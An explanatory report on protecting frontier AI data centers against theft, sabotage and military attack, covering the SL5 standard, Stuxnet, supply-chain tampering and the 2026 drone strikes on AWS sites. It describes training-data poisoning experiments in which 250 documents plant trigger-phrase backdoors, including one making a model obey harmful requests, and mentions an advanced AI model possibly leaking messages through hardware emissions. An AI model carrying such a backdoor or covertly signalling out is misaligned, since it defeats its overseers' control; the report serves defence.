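The standard therefore calls for monitoring as well, including a count of how much data leaves. A 10-megabit-per-second link can carry about 108 gigabytes a day. If the day's work should have produced 30 gigabytes and 100 went out, someone should cut the link and find out why. The count won't reveal data hidden inside answers of the expected length, so the standard also calls for a search for hidden data. That search is much harder, but on a slow link it can miss a lot and still be good enough.

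### Shielded rooms and alarms

Computers leak information through the weak radio signals their circuits give off and through slight changes in power use that depend on what they are doing. A sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes recover part of the data. It would be hard to collect terabytes of weights this way, but a cryptographic key may be only 256 bits long, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only that key to read them.

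All equipment on the closed network, including researchers' terminals, must stand in rooms built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier against radio signals and sound. The rooms normally have no windows, and pipes and cables that pass through the walls must not leave gaps in the barrier. Special equipment smooths the power supply so that nobody can infer the computers' activity from the power line.

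Inside the weight enclaves, the standard also requires shielded racks for the machines that process protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, letting through one ten-billionth of their power. The task force has not settled whether the full 100 decibels is needed. The racks also guard against the possibility that an advanced AI model might send a message out by varying its hardware's emissions.

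Shielding slows people's work, though not the computers. Staff can't bring in phones, use wireless equipment, hold video calls or work from home on anything that needs the closed network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who disagreed about such measures. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. Intelligence veterans have probably seen more attacks by states, but they are also used to working without phones.

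Pairs of interlocking doors at the entrances stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Sensors cover the entry points and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the sensitive material is locked in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within 5 minutes otherwise. A running server rack is hard to lock in a container, so the 5-minute rule will presumably apply to most of a data center. The walls, doors and racks have to delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to respond, as at a nuclear plant.

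### Chips that run only signed code

An ordinary computer, called the host, controls the AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the calculation. The host can usually read the accelerators' memory, so anyone who takes over its operating system can read the model weights stored there.

The standard reverses this by letting the accelerator control which parts of its memory the host can read, and the host can't override it. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before the host can access them. Traffic between accelerators is also encrypted. The chip runs only signed code, and accepts changes to its built-in control software only if the manufacturer has signed them. It can prove to a remote machine which software it started with (attestation), so that machine can check the software before sending any weights. Protection against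 physical tampering may include erasing secrets when someone tries to open the chip.

Someone who controls the host might still copy the weights out by running only approved operations in a particular order. To prevent this, the chip could accept only approved sequences of operations, or engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing. Both remedies make the chip less flexible, and researchers trying a new kind of model would have to wait for someone to check the new operations.

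Encryption and isolation may not themselves slow chips much. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims that the company's chips keep 98 percent of their performance with such protection switched on. That figure is the manufacturer's own, and the product provides less protection than the standard specifies. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a secure area in the host's processor, and makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attack.

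AI companies are still interested in protected computing. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have published a design in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the encrypted data, and Anthropic describes it as one component of protecting its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do. This type of computing ranked fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, but neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

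### Staff tiers and dual authorization

None of these machines can detect an authorized person who is working for someone else. The standard sorts every job into five tiers, from ordinary office access to the few custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire modeled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two tiers, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, and it closely monitors the custodians' use of sensitive systems. From the third tier up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The custodians must also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

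Two people, including at least one custodian, need to approve critical operations on weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither part works alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian has a 1 percent chance of secretly working for a foreign state. Among 50 custodians, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent, and the chance that at least two do is about 9 percent. Among 10 custodians, the figures are about 10 percent and 0.4 percent. Requiring two custodians therefore greatly reduces the risk, as does keeping the total number of custodians small. A real intelligence service would do better than these figures suggest, because it would try to recruit a second person once it had the first.

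Dual authorization requires a second qualified person to be available, including at night and in emergencies. The rules for entering the shielded rooms could take up much more staff time. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and someone from the top tier must constantly escort everyone below it. Read literally, these rules would require an ordinary researcher to have an escort all day, since every terminal on the closed network must be in a shielded room. In a later text, the SL5 Task Force describes vetting people in proportion to their unescorted access to weight enclaves. If the escort rule were likewise limited to those enclaves, most researchers could work normally in the other rooms.

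### RAND's secure inference data center

A facility that only runs finished models (inference) is easier to protect than one where people develop new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed from the start only for inference and meant to reach SL5.

RAND divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A diode might, for example, have a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it work backward. The facility still has to receive questions and send answers, so one-way links alone can't seal it. But they let designers separate the two paths, so that a component exposed to hostile questions has no direct way to send anything back.

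The designers would use formal verification for the most important components and for the rules the parts use to communicate. This means proving mathematically that a design meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. Such proofs are laborious and get much harder as a system grows, which is a good reason to leave out every feature and circuit the facility doesn't need. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so it won't help if someone has swapped a chip for an altered one or if the specification omits a way for data to escape.

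The software stays fixed after that, because a change could invalidate the proof. Few people may enter the center. RAND accepts that these limits and the restricted connections make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and trial projects. A military analyst may well accept an older model that can't search the internet in exchange for confidence that no foreign state has read the questions or altered the answers, but a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would not.

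Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, approach the same problem through safety engineering. They start with the losses an owner can't accept and then consider the attackers. They treat availability, connectivity, the movement of materials and the presence of people as things an owner trades off against protection. RAND's center gives up much connectivity and human presence for protection.

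In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. It now says that the inference centers it proposes can be built today with proven technology. Much of the change is because the new claim covers only inference, while the earlier judgment also covered training and research. RAND recommends detailed design and a prototype as next steps, so nobody has yet tested the claim with a determined attack on a real building.

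### Why research insights are harder to protect

Unlike model weights, research secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, can't be kept in one place. From 2012 to 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who steals a year's worth of insights needs only a little over a third as many chips to get the same result.

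Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen research insight can improve every model the thief trains later, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The insight may be worth more than the weights to a strong competitor, but a small criminal group could only sell it.

Limiting outbound data doesn't protect research ideas, because they take up so little space. A clear description of a new training method might take up 10 kilobytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link can send in less than a tenth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone could learn the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by overhearing a phone call. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

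More people also need access to training methods than to model weights. A few people can look after a file of weights, but the engineers who run the training have to know a new method before the company can use it. Some of those engineers may later join a competitor. Some insights become visible as soon as the company sells a product that uses them, which no security measure can prevent.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, six of which apply only to insights. They include looking over someone's shoulder, hiring a former employee and drawing a researcher into conversation. The 20 experts consulted considered attacks through people the greatest danger. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. A newer problem is that an AI coding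 assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't authorized to see it.

The main defense is to divide the secrets so that nobody knows all of them. At the second of the study's five levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth separates the groups' data cryptographically, so a spy in one group can't read another group's files. At the fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. Employees discuss this work only in approved places and face travel restrictions, and the company may house them on site.

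Such rules would damage the research they protect. Progress in AI often comes from combining ideas from different specialties, and the divisions prevent this. Good researchers can also leave to work elsewhere. The experts largely accepted both these drawbacks and the need for strong measures against states. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the drawbacks for a particular company, and the study leaves that decision to the company.

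A company doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. For example, the study suggests it could protect weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. This makes sense if spies mostly want the finished model, but it is risky if they work for a well-funded competitor that can train its own.

### What remains unsolved

The task force lists what it doesn't know. One difficulty is training a single model across several sites, which companies may want to do because no single site has enough power. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, and an uncompressed update is about as large as the weights themselves. A limit on outgoing data that keeps a thief from copying the weights therefore also keeps the sites from training together.

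Computers that share updates less often need less bandwidth to train a model together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of computers trains alone for perhaps 100 steps before sharing what it has learned. If a step takes 10 seconds and an update is 2 terabytes, sharing after every 100 steps instead of every step would cut the required bandwidth from 1.6 terabits per second to 16 gigabits per second. Even one exchange a day would need about 185 megabits per second, more than 18 times the 10-megabit limit.

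The standard requires anything above the limit to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. The task force gives the speculative example of couriers carrying updates once a day for some types of training. Nobody has shown that frontier training works well with such long gaps between updates, and every courier trip is another chance for theft. The task force is also unsure whether encrypted long-distance connections can withstand attacks by a state.

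Vetting is also difficult, because a private employer can check court records and interview former colleagues but can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign service. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can watch its staff. The later text from the SL5 Task Force offers two options: a formal partnership in which the government investigates applicants, or five tiers of vetting run by the industry itself. The task force considers the partnership stronger, but setting it up may require new laws. The shielded rooms also lack an outside check. The company's own security chief certifies them, and the task force asks whether that provides meaningful assurance.

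Incoming data is also dangerous. An attacker can plant text or code on the internet, hoping a company will train on it, and the resulting model may behave normally until a certain phrase makes it reveal secrets. The standard keeps all outside data in the staging area until automated screening has cleared it, but the task force says that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Human review can't make up for this, because reviewers see only the documents that the screening flags, not the poisoned ones it misses. If the screening wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a billion documents, reading those 100,000 documents at five minutes each would take one person about four years. Version 0.1 lets a company review only a sample.

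The last difficulty is the supply of suitable chips. Today's accelerators lack some of the required protections, and engineers can't add them to a finished chip, so AI companies have to persuade manufacturers to include them during design, years before delivery. Each AI company would also like several suppliers, in case one has been compromised, but few manufacturers make chips good enough for frontier AI. The task force doesn't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for 2028 or 2029. Companies that wait to ask for them will have to protect their weights with whatever chips they can buy.

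## Covert sabotage of a data center

Sabotage, unlike theft, only requires getting something into a facility, such as a faulty part, altered control software, or a few hundred public web documents that a company later uses for training.

Sabotage can also look like bad luck, because pumps wear out, chips fail and training runs go wrong for innocent reasons. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips normally loses 500 a month, give or take about 20 by chance. If losses rose to 600, engineers would know that something had changed, but they couldn't tell from the count alone whether the cause was hot weather, a poor production batch or an enemy. This uncertainty is a large part of sabotage's appeal to a state that wants to slow a rival, since the victim doesn't know whom to punish.

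### Stuxnet at Natanz

The best-documented case comes from Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant fed uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. The site was guarded and its control systems had no internet connection, but malicious software now called Stuxnet still got in. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel.

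Stuxnet attacked the plant's operational technology, the computers that run machinery. Langner (2013) analyzed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, which strained their rotors. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop so that neither the operators nor the automatic alarms received the true pressure.

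The later attack, from 2009, was simpler. About once a month, it either sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. It suspended the program that updated the speed readings, so any screen would have kept showing the last normal value, and no recording was needed.

Langner thinks the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to shorten their working lives, because sudden mass destruction would have led engineers to the cause. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that broke often, so a few more failures were easy to explain away. According to Aanonsen, managers at Natanz blamed human error.

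An unknown person submitted an early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malicious software, in 2007, but nobody recognized it. A Belarusian antivirus company found a later version in 2010, so the code existed for about three years before anyone identified it. It may have spent less time inside Natanz, since an Iranian official said in November 2010 that the virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months" earlier.

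The damage Stuxnet did is harder to establish. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked out from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 at its peak and normally lost up to 10 percent a year, or up to about 220 in three months. The motor frequency that Stuxnet treats as normal also matches that of Iran's centrifuges almost exactly. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor equipment the code looks for, or rule out that the centrifuges failed because they came from a badly made batch. Iran's president admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

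Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from two years, Langner's figure, to none. Albright's institute later concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium, according to the Iran Times. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, saw at best a temporary drop in the rate of enrichment. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) found the evidence of any impact inconclusive and thought the 2009 version might have helped Iran on balance.

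Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, so Stuxnet didn't stop the program. The stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can observe that. Iran also made its own centrifuges and, unlike most data centers, kept more than a full set of spares, with about 5,000 in storage and 4,000 in operation in the summer of 2010. Langner thinks that even destroying every running centrifuge would not have delayed Iran by more than two years.

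### Power and cooling controls

A data center relies on the same kind of industrial controllers as Natanz, which read temperatures and pressures and adjust pumps, valves, chillers and electrical switches. A rack of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. If the coolant stops, the chips soon have to shut down. A saboteur might prefer to keep the chips slightly too hot for months, so that they fail early.

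Commands from a computer can also break heavy electrical equipment. In a simulated cyberattack in March 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory showed that such an attack could physically destroy a large generator, according to an article published by AFIO (2020), an association of former US intelligence officers. Natanz lost power in April 2021 after an explosion, and The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) raised the possibility that the blackout alone had ruined centrifuges. AI chips tolerate a power cut much better than spinning centrifuges do, and a training run can restart from its last saved copy, so a brief blackout would set a data center back by hours rather than months.

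The basic defense is to put the controllers on their own network, separate from the office computers and the machines that run AI models. That would stop an intruder who gets in with a stolen email password, but it would not have been enough to protect Natanz. Langner argues that the attackers crossed the gap by infecting the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, who unknowingly carried the software inside. He thinks people who put their faith in air gaps, antivirus programs and software updates have misunderstood the attack. To guard against this route, a site can lend contractors laptops that never leave the building and check every file before it reaches a controller.

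Operators also need readings that don't pass through the controllers. Stuxnet could falsify pressure readings because they passed through the controller before reaching the screen. It couldn't hide changes in sound, and Langner points out that experienced staff would probably have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

In a data center, a separate set of thermometers and meters could do the same job, with its own wiring and its own display. Physics then provides a cross-check, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips has to come out as heat:

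heat removed = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If the chips draw 100 megawatts and the cooling water warms by 10 degrees Celsius, about 2,400 kilograms of water must be passing through every second. If the control screen still shows 2,400 but an independent thermometer shows the water warming by 15 degrees, either the flow has fallen to about 1,600 kilograms per second or an instrument is wrong, and someone should go and check. A saboteur would have to falsify both systems consistently to hide the change. Simple mechanical cutoffs that work without software protect the equipment if nobody checks in time.

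### The Gladstone study

Some attacks on a data center take minutes but shut it down for a year because the owner can't get a replacement part. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed public account of this problem. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data center executives. In November 2024, they toured a large AI data center with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel.

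According to Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a special forces operator thought that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center worth about $2 billion. When asked how long the site would take to get running again, its head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." The article also describes a real attack on one component of a similar data center, which would have taken the whole site offline for months if it had succeeded.

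The study is good evidence that people with relevant experience consider these sites easy to cripple, but much weaker evidence for any particular number. The sources are mostly anonymous, and the public version redacts the components and methods, so outsiders can't check the price of the attack or tell whether it would have looked like an accident. The repair estimate is one manager's spoken answer about one site. The authors also say that cheap additions would block the simplest versions of the attack, and some owners may have installed them since. Gladstone, like anyone who sells security advice, has an interest in officials taking the problem seriously.

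Harris and Harris are also worried about Chinese-made components, which they say are in the overwhelming majority of transformer substations and could serve as back doors, or hidden ways in. They add that back-door electronics have turned up in Chinese-made transformers, but the only support they give in the public version is a link to a news story.

China could also do damage by delivering equipment late, without tampering with it. Harris and Harris expect waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers to lengthen "mysteriously" as China keeps more of them for its own data centers. This prediction is hard to test because a worldwide building boom would also lengthen the wait, and they acknowledge that buyers would attribute the delays to demand. IAPS recommends that governments map which components come from China and then move production to more trusted places. Harris and Harris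 think moving production would take years.

### Why repair time matters

A rough measure of what sabotage costs an owner is the average working time lost per year:

expected months lost per year = chance of loss per year × months to repair

Suppose a data center has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its main transformer to sabotage, and a replacement takes 12 months to deliver and install.

| Invented site | Chance of loss per year | Months out of action | Expected months lost per year |
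|---|---|---|---|
| No spare | 5% | 12 | 0.60 |
| Better protection halves the chance | 2.5% | 12 | 0.30 |
| Spare transformer in storage | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Better protection and a spare | 2.5% | 2 | 0.05 |
| Idle standby site takes over | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |

If a month out of action costs $100 million, the better protection saves an average of $30 million a year and the spare saves $50 million. The spare also works just as well after a fire or a manufacturing fault. Its value relative to other measures against the same threat doesn't depend on the 5 percent probability, which nobody really knows, because shortening the repair from 12 months to 2 always removes five-sixths of the loss.

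A spare transformer has to survive the attack, so it shouldn't be stored next to the one it replaces. The owner also has to find the cause of the failure before connecting the spare. If corrupted control software destroyed the first transformer, it could destroy the second as well. Iran, for example, may have spent months installing new centrifuges run by controllers that were still infected.

A standby site gives the best result in the table, but the owner must pay for a whole data center that normally sits idle. A more realistic choice is to split the work between two sites of half the size. If each independently has the same 5 percent chance a year of a 12-month outage, the average loss is still 0.6 months of full output a year. But the chance of losing both sites in the same year is only 0.25 percent, compared with 5 percent for losing a single full-size site.

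That figure holds only if the two losses are independent. If half of the risk comes from a flaw in a model of electrical transformer that both sites use, the chance of losing both rises to at least 2.5 percent, ten times as much. A second site protects best when it has different equipment. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers partly for redundancy, which makes sense for the country as a whole if the centers don't all depend on the same few suppliers.

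Governments can shorten repair times for everyone. Anthropic has proposed strengthening US production of critical grid components and turbines and building strategic reserves of them. IFP, an American policy institute, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize chosen orders for transformers and gas turbines. A reserve would help most if data centers agreed on a few standard designs, because many large transformers are custom-built and one site's spare may not fit another.

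### Compromised hardware and firmware

A saboteur can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. According to IAPS, this risk applies to cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers, and parts from outside China may also be compromised.

Harris and Harris single out the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main circuit board that monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors. It keeps working when the server is off, and it can read the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. Someone who controlled these chips could interfere with servers below the level where most security software operates. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of them, so a single flaw could affect much of the industry. A manufacturer or a government might also openly build in a way to disable machines.

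Inspecting parts on delivery catches only crude tampering. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No data center owner can do that. Harris and Harris aim for something more modest, security good enough that a victim can tell who carried out an attack, so that a state has to fear retaliation.

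Data center owners can require signed firmware and attestation for the rest of their equipment, as the SL5 standard does for AI chips. Signatures don't help if the manufacturer is compromised, so the authors also recommend using several suppliers, including for firmware, and a simpler American-made management chip that others can easily examine.

Using more suppliers raises the chance that some servers are compromised but lowers the chance that all of them are. Suppose that each supplier has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. An owner who buys everything from one supplier has a 10 percent chance of losing all the servers. If the owner splits the order evenly between two independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 19 percent, but the chance that both are falls to 1 percent. This helps a site that has to keep running, since half the servers would probably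 survive. It can hurt secrecy, because a single compromised machine in the wrong place may be enough to leak secrets.

### Corrupted training data

Text planted in a model's training data can make the model malfunction as well as leak secrets. Attackers usually use such data poisoning to create a backdoor, a hidden fault that only a certain trigger phrase sets off. Ordinary tests don't contain the phrase, so they don't reveal the fault.

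*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that trained 72 language models from scratch to test researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That assumption was reassuring because the largest models train on so much text that even a tiny share is enormous.

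The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

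The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Reaching 0.1 percent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

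The experiments don't show that 250 documents would cripple a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish after a trigger is also a simple behavior to teach, and more complicated sabotage might need more examples. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training, and earlier studies disagree on whether it does. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

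Even so, the result means that screening has to catch nearly all poisoned documents to be much of an obstacle to a state. If a filter removes 90 percent of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 2,500, which a state could manage. A filter that catches 99.9 percent would raise the number to 250,000, and that many similar documents would be much easier to notice. Owners can also search the finished model for hidden triggers, though Souly and colleagues list both filtering and detection among the defenses that need more research.

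### Signed and reproducible training runs

Someone inside the company, or a corrupted machine, could also alter a training run after the data has passed screening. To detect this, the company can compute a fingerprint of every data file, program and setting. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Two responsible people sign the list of fingerprints, and the machines reject anything that doesn't match it.

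Signatures protect the run's inputs but not the calculation itself. To check the calculation, the company can make the run reproducible. It records the order of the data and every random choice, saves the model at regular intervals, and later repeats some of the intervals on different machines to see whether the results agree.

A company that repeats 20 randomly chosen intervals of a 1,000-interval run uses about 2 percent more computing. If a saboteur has corrupted 100 intervals, the check has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If he has corrupted only 5, the chance is about 10 percent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch steady interference, such as a slow degradation meant to waste months of work, than one brief, well-aimed change.

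The comparison is also inexact, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. The company can force a fixed order, which usually slows the computation, or accept small differences and risk missing a careful saboteur whose changes are just as small. The second set of machines should also have different firmware, or the same hidden fault could produce the same wrong answer on both sets.

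Repeating a run does not protect against poisoned data, because the second run learns from the same documents and acquires the same backdoor. If someone finds the trigger later, the company can use the recorded data order to look up when the poisoned documents entered the run, go back to the last copy of the model saved before then, and train again without them. It loses the work done since that copy, which could be weeks, but not the whole model.

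## Drones, missiles and open attack

An open attacker doesn't disguise the damage as an accident. The fences, cameras and guards around most data centers are meant to stop people and do nothing against a drone launched from another country. This weakness was mostly theoretical until 2026.

### The March 2026 strikes

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. Iran's strikes damaged three data centers run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data center research body, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

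AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". Each zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network, far enough from the other zones that a fire or blackout should affect only one. The zones still have to exchange data quickly, so they all lie within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

According to AWS's status log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), "objects" hit a data center in one of the company's three UAE zones at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, while fighting the fire. For the first five hours AWS reported only a "localized power issue". The other two zones kept running, and customers who had spread their work across zones noticed little.

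At about ten the next morning, a second zone began to fail. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone but not two, so errors rose sharply. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region. Existing machines in the third zone kept working, though some services there depended on the two damaged zones.

Late on March 2, US time, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had exploded close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

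Three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem reported disruption. Few people outside the Gulf would have noticed. Chan contrasts this with earlier AWS software failures, which knocked out services around the world.

### From hours to months

AWS's estimates of the recovery time in the UAE kept growing:

| Date of update | Expected recovery in the UAE |
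|---|---|
| March 1 | Several hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No date; data held only in the first damaged zone is beyond recovery |

The Bahrain region did worse, losing one zone in March and a second in April, which made the whole region unavailable. In September AWS gave up on restoring anything stored only there and promised its next update for early 2027. By mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS had not announced that either region was restored.

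Most customers recovered by moving to other regions. In Bahrain, AWS urged customers to leave after the first loss, and most had left before the second, weeks later, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers with no copy elsewhere permanently lost their data.

AWS wrote in September that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In nuclear security terms, its design basis threat (the threat a site is designed to withstand) was an accident in one availability zone. A fire or power cut in one zone would not affect the others, but an enemy with enough drones could attack all of them.

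An AI training site may be harder to replace than an ordinary cloud data center, because a cloud customer can run the same program in another zone, while a large training run may need every chip on the campus. A finished model takes up only terabytes, so its owner can easily keep a copy abroad in case missiles destroy the site. But the copy gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from, so it needs the same protection as the original.

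### What Iran claimed

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Iran's Fars News Agency gave the most specific explanation, writing that the attack in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new* (Kahn, 2026).

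Amazon has confirmed the drone strikes and the damage but declined to comment on Iran's reason for the attack. The US military uses AWS, and Kahn notes reports that it used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence and target identification during the strikes on Iran. None of this shows that military work was running in the buildings Iran hit. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive workloads on US soil, but that some contractor data and "non-operational" data in the Gulf might have been affected.

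Iran may also have had economic reasons. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argue that the strikes punished important American companies and their Gulf customers, and served as a warning of further attacks. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran also declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate targets.

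The Revolutionary Guard later claimed another attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, and Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. This may be how Bahrain lost its second zone, but Amazon blamed only "the ongoing conflict" in its short statement.

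In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The video included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters the map was correct.

### Distance and walls

Distance is the cheapest protection against a truck bomb because blast pressure falls quickly as the blast spreads. A standard engineering rule is that the distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so a charge eight times as heavy requires only twice the distance. A wide empty strip and a strong vehicle barrier can therefore protect against quite large truck bombs, but they don't help against a drone, which can fly over them and explode at the wall.

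Reinforced concrete walls and roofs can stop fragments and the small warheads of many drones. A light outer screen of steel mesh may make a drone explode before it reaches anything valuable. Ukraine has built similar shelters around many of its electrical transformers. A large ballistic missile carries far more explosive and arrives much faster, and walls and a roof that could stop one would be too thick and expensive for a building that covers many hectares.

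The chillers, cooling towers, transformers and generators that keep a data center's servers running usually stand outdoors, on the roof or beside the building, because they need large amounts of air or have to connect to power lines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, notes that an attacker who destroys some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. The servers may then be unusable for months, even if they are undamaged.

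A solid concrete box would protect a chiller from drones but also cut off its air. Designers can instead use thick louvers or staggered walls, which block fragments while letting air flow around corners, but these need more space and fan power. They can also divide the equipment into separate groups with blast walls between them. If ten groups each cool a tenth of the chips, losing one to a hit reduces output by a tenth. Separate groups also let firefighters cut power to one building without shutting down the whole site.

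### Why burial is difficult

Rock or deep soil protects better than any practical concrete roof, and data centers already operate in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. A frontier AI site is much harder to bury because all its heat has to get out.

Every opening for cooling air leaves a gap in a site's protection. If a site turned 500 megawatts of electricity into heat and removed it with air that warmed by 15 degrees Celsius, about 29,000 cubic meters of air would have to pass through every second. At a brisk 10 meters per second, that would require about 2,900 square meters of openings for the outgoing air, the area of 11 tennis courts, and the same again for the incoming air.

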